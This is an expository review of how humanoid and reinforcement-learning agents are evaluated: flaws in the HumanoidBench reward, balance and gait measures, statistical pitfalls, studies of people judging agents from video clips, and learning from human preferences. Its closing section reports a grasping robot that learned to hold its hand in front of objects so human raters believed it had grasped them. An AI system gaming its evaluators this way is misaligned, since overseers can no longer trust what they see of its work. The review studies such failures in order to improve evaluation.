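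- The speed factor $s$ is 1 at any speed of 1 m/s or more, although the stated goal is to stay close to 1 m/s.

A robot that walks upright at 1 m/s can earn the same reward as one that leans 25 degrees and rushes forward at 3 m/s, until the second one falls.

Meser and colleagues tested the HumanoidBench reward with model predictive control (MPC), which needs no training. At every step, the controller simulates possible movements a short way into the future and carries out the start of the best plan. One version used only the HumanoidBench reward, and a second, shaped version added terms for posture, balance, the direction the robot faces and the strength of its movements.

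They call the original reward uninformative because it gave the planner too little guidance towards sensible movement. In the Push task, for example, the robot has to move a box to a target on a table. With the original reward, it went for the target as fast as possible and ended up in a posture it could not recover from.

### What happens after two seconds

Meser and colleagues describe a Walk episode as lasting two seconds. The controller with the original reward starts well, so its total over two seconds is fairly high. When the simulation continues past that point, its median reward over six runs drops almost to zero, while the controller with the shaped reward stays at the maximum of 1. A controller that earned 1 per step for two seconds and nothing afterwards would get 100% of the possible score in a two-second test and 25% in an eight-second one.

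They blame the short episodes, because a controller gains nothing from keeping its balance if the test is about to end. They propose longer episodes and repeated tasks with changing goals. In their version of Push, a new target appears once the box has reached the old one, so the robot must still be able to act.

The explanation may be incomplete. On Walk, the planner looks only 0.35 seconds ahead, so for most of the episode it has no information about when the test ends. It may fall because it looks too short a time ahead to predict the consequences of its movements. A longer test would reveal the fall in either case.

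The figure of two seconds is also doubtful. Sferrazza and colleagues specify 1,000 steps at 50 control steps per second, or 20 seconds. The physics engine takes smaller steps of 0.002 seconds, and 1,000 of those make two seconds, so Meser and colleagues may have counted physics steps instead of control steps. If so, the trained agents in their comparison, whose scores they took from earlier work, had to walk ten times as long as the MPC controllers. The collapse after two seconds would still be real, because it doesn't depend on that comparison.

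*HIPC* (2026), which presents a planning and control method for humanoids, has a simple safeguard against this problem. It uses a two-second evaluation window but counts falls over the complete run.

### Joint speed as a measure of smoothness

Meser and colleagues also compared how smoothly the two controllers moved, using the average squared joint velocity:

$$S = \frac{1}{TJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\dot q_{t,j}^{\,2}$$

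Here $\dot q_{t,j}$ is the velocity of joint $j$ at step $t$, and $J$ is the number of joints. Lower values are better.

| Task | Shaped reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.45 ± 0.13 | 1.67 ± 0.87 |
| Stand | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 1.49 ± 0.23 |
| Push | 1.60 ± 0.14 | 1.66 ± 0.05 |

They conclude that the shaped reward gives consistently smoother movement on Stand and Walk. The numbers support this for Stand, where the robot with the original reward kept moving when it should have been still. On Walk, the difference of 0.22 is well within the stated spread of 0.87, so these runs don't show that either controller was smoother.

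Joint velocity is also an imperfect measure of smoothness. A joint that turns steadily at 1 radian per second has an average squared velocity of 1, and so does a joint that jerks back and forth between +1 and −1. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give a formula for jerkiness that would separate them:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu(o') - \mu(o)\rVert^2$$

This is the average squared change in the policy's action $\mu$ from one observation $o$ to the next, $o'$. If the actions were the joint velocities in the example, the steady joint would score 0 and the jerking one 4.

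### Survival, foot height and five gaits

Researchers still often present HumanoidBench results as learning curves of return. *FastTD3* (2025), for example, shows such curves for 39 tasks, with the mean and standard deviation over three runs. Other studies of humanoids report how the robot moved, but few compare agents with similar returns.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots*, compared an example method from Isaac Lab, a robot-training toolkit, with a version that had three extra reward terms for a regular gait. During training, they counted how many of 1,000 simulated robots stayed up. Screenshots taken after 200,000 training steps show that the robots trained with the example method kept their balance but stood still, although the command was to walk at 0.625 m/s. If all 1,000 robots did this, the survival count would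 be perfect even though each robot's speed would be 0.625 m/s below the target.

Li and colleagues also timed the gait cycles on the physical robot. With the example method, cycles lasted from 0.119 to 0.372 seconds, so the robot had no steady rhythm. The study reports no returns, and the two methods had different rewards, so we can't say whether the return would have hidden the difference.

Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, looked at foot height and stride symmetry. They trained a very simple two-legged model to walk, then trained one full humanoid with rewards for speed and for resembling that model, and another for speed alone. Plots of the pelvis and feet at 1 and 4 m/s show that the speed-only humanoid lifted its feet less and took uneven strides.

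They judged both properties from the plots. Their only table of errors covers 4 m/s and shows how far each humanoid's movement was from that of the simple model. The error was 44% lower on average with the additional reward, but for the height of the left foot it was only 2.4% lower. Training had directly rewarded this resemblance, so a lower error doesn't show that the gait is better in any other way. A direct measure of asymmetry would be easy to compute from the average stride lengths of the two legs, $\ell_L$ and $\ell_R$:

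$$A = \frac{|\ell_L - \ell_R|}{(\ell_L + \ell_R)/2}$$

For example, strides of 0.6 and 0.4 metres give an asymmetry of 0.4. Liu and Lau do not compare returns either, though they could have scored both humanoids on speed alone.

In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot learned to walk, goose-step, run, climb stairs and jump. The study lists separate measures for each gait, including joint tracking, success rate and posture stability. Returns are not comparable across gaits because the rewards differ. For instance, forward speed has a weight of 20 in running, 5 in walking and 0 in jumping.

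The separate measures are also hard to compare. According to the text, a higher posture-stability value means less torso sway. Jumping has a value of 8.6 and walking 2.3, which would make jumping by far the steadier gait, yet its estimated success rate is only 83%, against 95% for walking. Wu and colleagues warn that the values are not strictly comparable across gaits. They also give no formula for posture stability, so a reader can't work out what the 8.6 means.

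In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), the Puppeteer method earned about the same return as TD-MPC2 on seven of eight humanoid tasks, but the students who compared their movements preferred Puppeteer's. On the remaining task, climbing stairs, TD-MPC2 earned a higher return because it moved faster, but it rolled up the stairs while Puppeteer walked. The study also reports average torso height, which could help a program distinguish rolling from walking.

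### Measuring two robots with the same return

Suppose two robots have to walk at 1 m/s for 20 seconds, or 1,000 time steps. In a simplified version of the Walk reward, a robot earns its speed in metres per second at each time step, up to 1, and earns nothing after it falls.

The steady robot walks at 0.8 m/s and never falls, so it earns 800 in every episode. The hasty robot runs at 1.5 m/s and finishes six of its ten episodes, earning 1,000 in each. It falls after 10 seconds in the other four and earns 500 in each, so its average return is also 800.

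**Balance.** The fall rate over $N$ episodes is

$$F = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the robot fell in episode $i$ and 0 otherwise. It is 0% for the steady robot and 40% for the hasty one. To include the time to fall, a researcher can average the time each robot stays up, counting 20 seconds for an episode without a fall. This gives 20 seconds for the steady robot and 16 for the hasty one.

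Fall rates are comparable only if the studies define a fall in the same way. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) counts a lean of more than 30 degrees as a failure. *StableMimic* (2026) counts a fall when the robot leans more than 60 degrees or its pelvis drops below 0.5 metres. *Movens-Zero* (2026) sets the limit at 85 degrees, or 60 if the body is also low, and the robot must stay past the limit for at least 11 frames in a row. A robot that leans 45 degrees and catches itself, with its pelvis still above 0.5 metres, has therefore failed by the first definition but has not fallen by the other two.

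**Stability.** A robot can stay up and still come close to falling. If $z_t$ is the cosine of the angle between the torso and the vertical, the average tilt is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\arccos z_t$$

Suppose the steady robot leans 5 degrees on average and the hasty one 20 degrees. HumanoidBench would give both the full reward for being upright.

An average can hide a single near-fall, so the worst moment is worth reporting too. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing a requirement as a formula and calculating how close the robot came to breaking it. For the rule "never lean more than 30 degrees", this margin is

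$$\rho = \min_t\,(30^\circ - \theta_t)$$

If the steady robot tilts at most 12 degrees and the hasty robot reaches 28 degrees in an episode it finishes, their margins are 18 and 2 degrees. A negative margin means the robot broke the rule.

Another way to test stability is to push the robot and time its recovery. *AnSER* (2026) runs 2,000 trials with random disturbances and counts a robot as recovered once its speed error is below 0.05 m/s. If that means the error relative to the commanded speed, neither invented robot could count as recovered, because their normal speeds are off by 0.2 and 0.5 m/s. A fairer test for them is whether they return to their speed before the push.

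Suppose the steady robot recovers from nine of ten pushes, taking 2 seconds on average, and the hasty robot recovers from five, taking 1 second on average. The hasty robot looks better on recovery time alone because its five failures are left out of the average. *HIPC* warns about the same problem when measuring how long a fallen robot takes to get up. One remedy is to count each failure as the full time limit. With a limit of 10 seconds, the averages become 2.8 seconds for the steady robot and 5.5 for the hasty one.

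Leaving out failed runs can distort other measures in the same way. *SONIC* (2025) averages its motion-tracking errors over successful motions only, so readers have to consider them together with the success rate. *StableMimic* calculates success over all 100 trials.

**Progress.** The simplest measure is the distance covered. The steady robot averages 16 metres and the hasty one 24, so both averages miss the commanded 20 metres by 4. But the hasty robot covers 30 metres when it finishes and 15 when it falls, and its average error per episode is 8 metres.

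Speed error shows the difference more directly. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the root-mean-square error:

$$e_v = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - v_{\text{cmd}})^2}$$

where $v_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded speed. For the steady robot, it is 0.2 m/s. For the hasty robot, it is 0.5 m/s while it is running and 0.63 m/s if the time on the ground counts as a speed of zero.

| Measure | Steady robot | Hasty robot |
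|---|---|---|
| Average return | 800 | 800 |
| Fall rate | 0% | 40% |
| Average time upright | 20 s | 16 s |
| Average tilt | 5° | 20° |
| Recoveries from ten pushes | 9 | 5 |
| Average distance | 16 m | 24 m |
| Speed error, including time on the ground | 0.20 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

Reporting several measures together takes little space. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports a speed error of 0.46 m/s and 21 falls in 1,024 simulated runs. With that many runs, the 95% confidence interval for the fall rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. In a separate test with strong pushes, the robot recovered from about 98% of the falls and was upright again after 1.5 seconds on average.

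### Movements that the measures miss

All of these measures depend on someone having thought of the problem in advance. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for Digit, a humanoid robot, with rewards only for matching the commanded speed and orientation. The simulated robot learned to move by hopping with both feet together. Speed error and fall rate would not have revealed the problem, because the robot followed its commands. After noticing the hopping, they added a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground, with a short grace period. The same quantity could also be used to measure behaviour, but nobody would think to compute it without first seeing or imagining a robot that hops.

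Measurements could also miss a robot that walks in circles. Besides speed error, *ADAPT* measures sideways drift and change of heading between the start and end of the test. If a robot walks exactly one circle at the commanded speed, all three are zero, because it ends where it started, facing the same way. *AnSER* measures how far the robot is from where it should be after 10 seconds, which would detect the circle.

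There isn't even an agreed definition of what such measures are supposed to capture. Rachum and colleagues point out that papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents use the word "behavior" without defining it formally. They propose that a behaviour measure is any function that assigns a number to a policy:

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. This is useful because researchers must state exactly what they mean by "jerky" or "unstable". But it doesn't help them choose a measure, since average return also assigns a number to a policy.

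In practice, Rachum and colleagues' measures are narrower, because they depend only on which actions the policy would choose in a fixed set of situations, not on what happens next. The jerkiness formula is a measure of this kind, but fall rate and distance are not. Such measures need no new simulations, but the choice of situations can make them misleading. For example, if overtaking is measured by whether a car changes lanes 20 metres behind another vehicle, a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres will get a low value even if it overtakes just as often. A measure of hopping based on one robot's poses could similarly give a low value to a robot that hops with its knees bent.

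### When every controller can win

More measures also give researchers more chances to find one that favours their method. Van Marum and colleagues compared several controllers on the physical Digit robot. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, the manufacturer's controller averaged 0.74 m/s, one trained with a clock-based reward averaged 1.04 m/s, and one trained with the single-foot reward averaged 1.13 m/s. The manufacturer's controller used the least energy per metre, and a retrained version of the single-foot controller withstood every push. A researcher could make a different controller look best by reporting only speed accuracy, only energy use or only resistance to pushes.

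The push results also show how easily a few trials can mislead. A falling weight pulled the robot five times at each combination of force and duration, or until the first failure. The original single-foot controller sometimes did better against a stronger push than a weaker one. Some of this may be luck, because a controller that survives 80% of pushes has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five. The retrained version was trained on pushes close to those in the test, so its perfect record may not carry over to other disturbances.

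Chance differences become more likely with every measure. If two robots are in fact equally good and a researcher compares them on ten independent measures, the probability that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Walking measures usually overlap because a fall also shortens the distance, so the real figure will often be lower. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a test of robots in changing surroundings, uses the Holm correction for its many comparisons between policies. For ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The correction only works if researchers count all the tests they ran, including those they leave out of the paper.

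### Deciding what counts before the test

Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise researchers to define success in detail before they start. They describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Of the three authors present, two called this a failure and one called it a success. The group also recommends that the person who designs the behaviour write the criteria and someone else judge the runs, because a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities.

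They also recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers for every run. In one of their tests, a pair of robot arms had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy succeeded in 4 of 23 runs, but the rubric showed that it flipped the pancake every time and usually failed to pick it up afterwards. For a walking robot, the questions could be whether it moved in the commanded direction, whether both feet left the ground together, and whether it was still standing at the end.

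The evaluator should not know which policy is running, and runs of different policies should alternate within one session, so that expectations don't influence the judgement. Alternating also helps keep changes in the surroundings from distorting the comparison. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but in none of eight after the researchers reorganised the laboratory.

Their example report shows why it helps to describe failures. Two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, which is too small a difference to say that either is better. The first mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar. The second picked it up in all 20 runs, and in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place. Improving the two policies would therefore mean working on different problems.

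Later work builds on this advice. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) checked recorded successes against the rubrics and corrected discrepancies. It also warns that overlapping confidence intervals do not prove that two policies perform equally well, and it tests the difference directly. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at many institutions compare pairs of policies on tasks they choose, without knowing which policy is which. *Beyond Binary Success* offers a way to check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is sufficient. The method also works for measures with more than two possible values.

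Most of this guidance comes from work on robot arms. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say it also applies to simulation, where a program can give every policy identical starting conditions and compute all the measures. They also urge researchers to publish the data from their evaluation runs, which would let others compute measures the original team did not think of.

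## Frogger: how well people pick the better agent from clips

Every case so far has depended on somebody watching an agent and correctly judging what it does. Several experiments have tested this ability by showing people short clips of agents with known scores and asking which agent is better. The main ones use video games and simulated driving, where the agent picks one of a few moves at each step. In the MuJoCo and Brax continuous control tasks, the agent instead sets a torque for every joint, so anything the experiments suggest about judging a Hopper or a Humanoid is an inference.

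### Moments where a mistake is costly

Somebody who has recorded 50 games must choose which few seconds to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, automate this choice by looking for states where the agent's next action matters most. Their algorithm relies on the agent's Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the future reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

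$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man reaches a junction where a ghost is coming from one side, and its Q-values for the four directions are 100, 95, 90 and −20. The state's importance is the highest value minus the lowest, which is 120. In an empty corridor with values of 100 and 98, it is 2. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent for 50 games, keeps the five most important states that are not too close together, and cuts a 40-step clip around each. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids showing near-duplicate situations.

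Amir and Amir tested how well people pick the better agent from clips, using 40 people and three Pac-Man agents that scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 on average. People watched clips of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. If half of the viewers would choose correctly from the other clips, these ratios mean that about 70% and 92%, respectively, would choose correctly from HIGHLIGHTS clips.

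The opening clips misled viewers most about the pair with the largest difference in score, which should have been the easiest to tell apart. Viewers often described the best agent as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it did take more risks early on. Watching an agent from the start for as long as time allows is probably the most natural way to inspect it, but it worked worst in this experiment.

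### Where two agents part ways

HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips for each agent separately. As Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out, two good agents may rate the same moments as important and act alike in them. Their clips will then look the same even if the agents differ everywhere else. DISAGREEMENTS, their alternative, builds a summary from both agents at once:

1. Run one agent, the leader, and check at every step which action the other agent would choose in the same state.
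2. Where the choices differ, let the other agent branch off for five steps and record where it goes.
3. Return to the branching point and continue with the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, score every disagreement by how far apart in value the two branches end.
5. Show the five highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out near-duplicates.

The score for a disagreement is

$$\text{Im} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|, \qquad V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)$$

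Here $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the final states of the leader and the other agent. $V_L$ and $V_D$ are the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, rescaled to make them comparable. If these estimates are 0.9 and 0.7 for the leader's final state and 0.2 and 0.4 for the other agent's, the score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

Amitai and Amir compare the ends of the branches because a disagreement can look serious without changing where the agents end up. Each agent may rate the other's move as poor, yet both may reach the same place a few steps later, in which case the disagreement scores zero.

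### The frog that looked indecisive

In the game Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, where it jumps from log to log. Amitai and Amir trained three agents. The expert scored about 110,000, an agent that was worse at perceiving oncoming cars scored 55,000, and a mid-range agent with half as much training scored 50,000.

They randomly divided 74 people into two groups. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The other saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos, each showing both agents, with a different agent leading in each one. Every video contained five clips of ten steps. For HIGHLIGHTS, they used a later version of the formula, which subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst. At the Pac-Man junction above, this version gives an importance of only 5, because the agent has three good ways out.

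The HIGHLIGHTS group often failed to pick the better agent. Amitai and Amir think, based on viewers' written explanations, that this was because of a single clip in which the expert jumped between logs and looked indecisive. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs.

The reported effect size, the rank-biserial correlation, gives the size of the improvement. When every answer is either right or wrong, it equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

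| Pair | Average scores | Gain with DISAGREEMENTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Expert and mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

Since no success rate can exceed 100%, at most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group can have picked the expert in either pair that included it. That is about what guessing would achieve, although the expert scored twice as much as its rivals. If the groups were equally large, each gain has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

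The p-values account only for chance variation in who took part. Everyone in the HIGHLIGHTS group apparently judged the expert by the same five clips, so one unrepresentative clip could mislead all of them in the two comparisons that included the expert. Another set of clips might have given a smaller gain. It is also less certain which agent in the closest pair is better than their scores of 55,000 and 50,000 suggest, because each score is an average over only ten games.

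It is also unclear which feature of DISAGREEMENTS helped. Its videos showed both agents together, starting from the same state, at moments selected because the agents differed. They also played more slowly so that viewers could follow two frogs. Testing the effect of the shared starting state alone would require videos that differ only in that feature.

Amitai and Amir asked the viewers how confident they were. Among those who chose correctly, confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the large gap in accuracy. This comparison leaves out viewers who chose wrongly, so it doesn't show whether they were as confident.

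The Pac-Man experiments gave a similar result. In the second, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS tripled the odds of a correct choice compared with random clips but did not raise confidence. Confidence and accuracy were sometimes related, though, as people who saw only the opening of the game were less accurate and, on two of the three pairs, less confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary feel sure because they don't know what it leaves out.

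### Driving agents with different habits

The frogs differed in skill. Amitai and Amir also ran a study in which no agent was better than another, which is closer to the problem of equal returns. Three agents drove on a simulated highway and learned to avoid collisions, but each had a different additional reward:

- ClearLane for driving fast with a large gap to the car in front
- SocialDistance for staying far from all the nearest cars
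- FastRight for driving fast in the rightmost lane

Forty-five people saw two pairs of these agents, FastRight with SocialDistance and ClearLane with FastRight, and had to say which agent in each pair showed a certain trait more strongly. Everyone used both kinds of summary.

Both methods misled viewers at some point. SocialDistance happened to be in the rightmost lane in all of its HIGHLIGHTS clips, so viewers could easily mistake it for an agent that prefers that lane. This largely explains why DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on that pair of agents (p = 0.014).

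On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some of its clips showed ClearLane with no other cars in its lane, so they didn't show how it behaves behind another car. ClearLane could drive faster than FastRight in those clips, and viewers took it for the agent that cared less about keeping its distance.

Both groups of clips were genuine and properly recorded, but they didn't include the situation that would have shown which agent was better. People's confidence again did not differ significantly between the methods, and most found them equally useful.

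### Good moments, bad moments and both

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested how much the choice of clips changes viewers' opinions. They made eleven kinds of summary of three Frogger agents: an optimized one, one with flawed perception and one averse to water. They compared 77 people's answers with the agents' results in 2,000 games.

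Sequeira and Gervasio asked viewers how much help each agent needed, then measured the mismatch between their answers and the number of lives the agent lost, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For the optimized agent, the mismatch was 0.41 when viewers saw only moments when the agent was certain what to do, and 0.37 when they saw only uncertain moments. It fell to 0.04 when they saw both kinds.

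The same clips can also help viewers answer one question but not another. Clips of common situations gave viewers an accurate idea of which agents would reach the highest levels, with a mismatch of 0.00, but a poor idea of which needed the most help, with a mismatch of 0.73. (This measure compares the three agents with each other, again from 0 to 1.) Clips of rare situations had the opposite result, with a mismatch of 0.92 for which agents would reach the highest levels and 0.03 for which needed the most help.

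Viewers who saw a summary with one clip of every kind made poor judgements and had the lowest confidence. Half of the clips showed rare or uncertain moments, which may have made the agents look worse than they were. No kind of summary gave viewers a correct idea of the agent that avoided water, whose behaviour hardly varied.

Overall, the kind of summary had little effect on confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing performance figures next to the clips, so that viewers don't have to guess from a few seconds of video how well the agent usually performs.

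### Searching for revealing starting states

All of these methods select from whatever happens in ordinary episodes. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for starting states that bring out varied behaviour. Their method, REACT, begins with ten random starting states and runs the policy from each. It then creates new starting states by combining and slightly changing the old ones, keeps the ten that score best, and repeats this 40 times. The score of an episode $\tau$ is

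$$F(\tau) = D_g(\tau) + \min_t \sqrt{(D_l(\tau)-D_l(t))^2 + (C(\tau)-C(t))^2}$$

$D_g$ is the distance between the episode's path and the nearest other path in the set. $D_l$ is the share of all positions that the agent visits, and $C$ is the average probability that the policy gives to the agent's actions. The minimum is over the other episodes $t$. An episode therefore scores well if its route is unusual, or if its coverage or certainty differs from every other episode's.

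In a small grid where an agent has to walk to a target, REACT found starting states from which the agent stood still. Random starting states didn't always reveal this. The agent had trained from only one starting state, and Altmann and colleagues deliberately stopped its training early.

They also tested a continuous control task in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. They scored each set of episodes by how much its returns varied. After 50,000 training steps, REACT's episodes scored about 0.8 and those from random starts 0.1. After 100,000 steps, REACT did no better than random starts, and after 150,000, both scored about 0.17 because the arm moved consistently from every starting position.

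That measure works poorly for agents with equal returns. The toy walker that stands still and the one that runs and falls both get a return of 10, so a set containing one episode of each would score zero. REACT's own score would separate these two because they take different paths, but it would not separate walkers that follow the same path with different gaits. Altmann and colleagues did not test whether people understand an agent better after watching REACT's episodes.

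### Viewers of simulated bodies

A few studies have asked people to judge simulated bodies like those in the earlier cases. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), viewers compared 1.5-second clips from tasks such as DeepMind's cheetah and were told to choose the one that better achieved the goal, such as running as fast as possible. The closer the clips' true returns were, the less often viewers chose the clip with the higher return. The viewers were the researchers themselves, so outsiders might do worse.

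People may still be able to tell apart two agents with equal returns. If one Hopper is upright and another is bent over, and both earn 2,000, their returns don't determine which choice is right. A fair test needs to ask about something else the simulator can measure, such as which torso is higher.

In *AlignDiff* (2023), three people compared videos of MuJoCo's Walker on five traits and could also call two videos equivalent. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and, for two traits, with the value in the simulator.

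| Trait | Agreed with each other | Same, without ties | Agreed with simulator | Same, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% | 86% | 97% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% | – | – |
| Preferred leg | 79% | 97% | – | – |
| Likeness to a human | 72% | 86% | – | – |

When people saw a difference in speed or height, they were nearly always right about its direction. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a difference. They agreed least about likeness to a human, the vaguest trait. This is the most direct evidence here for trusting people's judgments of simulated bodies, provided the question is specific and its answer is visible.

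Raters can agree much less often when the answer depends on physics they can't see. In *RIFT* (2026), pairs of raters compared MuJoCo scenes that AI systems had built from photographs. They agreed on which scene looked better in 69% of 150 comparisons, but on which was more ready for a robot to use in only 48%. For the second question, the confidence interval for agreement beyond chance included zero. The raters judged scenes rather than moving agents, but a video of a walking agent doesn't show forces and torques either.

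*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that three people all agreed on roughly 80% of 200 pairs of robot-arm videos. Three people choosing at random between two videos would all agree 25% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that viewers are right, because the same clip can mislead all of them, as the indecisive frog may have misled the HIGHLIGHTS group.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanTracker*, had six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compare simulated robots copying human movements. The experts saw two synchronised five-second clips, in random order, of different controllers copying the same movement. They first checked for falls and loss of balance, then for jitter, sliding feet and unnatural movement. They could also answer "Similar" or "Cannot compare".

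Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict these preferences and used it to score four controllers. On everyday movements, two of them, TWIST2 and SONIC, had nearly the same average joint error, 0.105 and 0.102 radians. But TWIST2 had a predicted preference score of 10 out of 100 and completed 60% of the movements, while SONIC scored 50 and completed 94%. The joint error hides much of this difference because it excludes what would have happened after a failure. The completion rate shows the difference without anyone having to watch clips, but it wouldn't show sliding feet.

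### Filming two walkers

For simulated bodies, the safest lesson is to start both agents from the same state. Wang and colleagues and *RobotArena ∞* (2025) both pair videos this way. Liu and colleagues match only the movement being copied, so in a clip that starts partway through the movement, each robot begins in whatever pose it has reached. MuJoCo's starting poses vary slightly, so a researcher has to give both agents the same starting state. Otherwise, one Hopper may look unsteady only because it began at a worse angle. The Frogger experiment changed several things at once, so it is still partly an inference that matching the starting states makes viewers more accurate.

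To select clips by disagreement between walking agents, the researcher would have to set a minimum difference in torques, because two agents almost never choose exactly the same ones and nearly every step would otherwise count as a disagreement. The branches would also have to be longer, since five steps of Humanoid last 0.075 seconds, which is too short to see a fall. HIGHLIGHTS has a related problem, because the worst possible set of torques may be one that no trained agent would use.

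The Frogger results also suggest that clips of walking agents should mix ordinary strides with near-falls. Ordinary strides alone would hide the risk of falling, while showing only near-falls might make a steady walker look as bad as an unsteady one. Such a mixture would also improve on the CNAP comparison, which filmed a single episode per agent, but none of these studies tested it on walking agents.

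Viewers also need something to compare against. *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (2025) put videos of different four-legged gaits side by side because people find it hard to rate how natural a single gait looks. Asking viewers for reasons may help too. *RobotArena ∞* found that people judged robot videos more accurately when they had to justify their choice in writing.

A viewer's confidence should count for little, although the evidence for this comes from games and driving. A matching test is a better check. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people see a summary of an agent and try to pick out that agent from three short videos. A researcher who believes that one Hopper is less steady could give viewers that description and new, unlabelled clips of both Hoppers. If the viewers can't match the clips to the right agent more often than chance, the difference may have been in the original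 clips and not in the agents.

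## A grasp that only looked real, and models that judge video

In the Frogger experiments, people judged agents that had finished training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgments to train agents, which learned to do whatever people preferred to see. A simulated Hopper learned to do backflips this way. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of an object, so that viewers thought it had grasped it.

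### Learning a backflip from pairs of clips

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard algorithm trains it to maximise a predicted reward, which comes from a neural network.
2. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
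3. The reward network adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers collected so far.

To fit the answers, the network needs a formula that turns rewards into choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With sums of 3 and 2, for example, the probability that the person chooses clip 1 is 73%. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the clip the person chose. This is 0.31 if they chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so an unexpected answer changes the network more than an expected one.

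People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. If the two clips' summed predicted rewards differ by 10, a single wrong answer adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the network less.

On eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, agents trained on 700 human answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. They gave more consistent answers when comparing two clips than when scoring one. The network learned much more from clips than from single frames.

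To teach the Hopper to backflip, the researchers answered 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent meanwhile collected about 70 hours of simulated experience, so people saw only around 1% of it. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the body's height. Training on it also produced a backflip, but the researchers found it much less elegant, and the formula has no term for elegance.

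### The hand in front of the object

The grasping robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so to a viewer it appeared to be holding the object when it was not. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth. OpenAI writes that this addressed the problem, but gives no counts of false grasps before and after the change.

The trick works because a camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point $x$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $z$ metres away appears in the picture at

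$$u = f\,\frac{x}{z}$$

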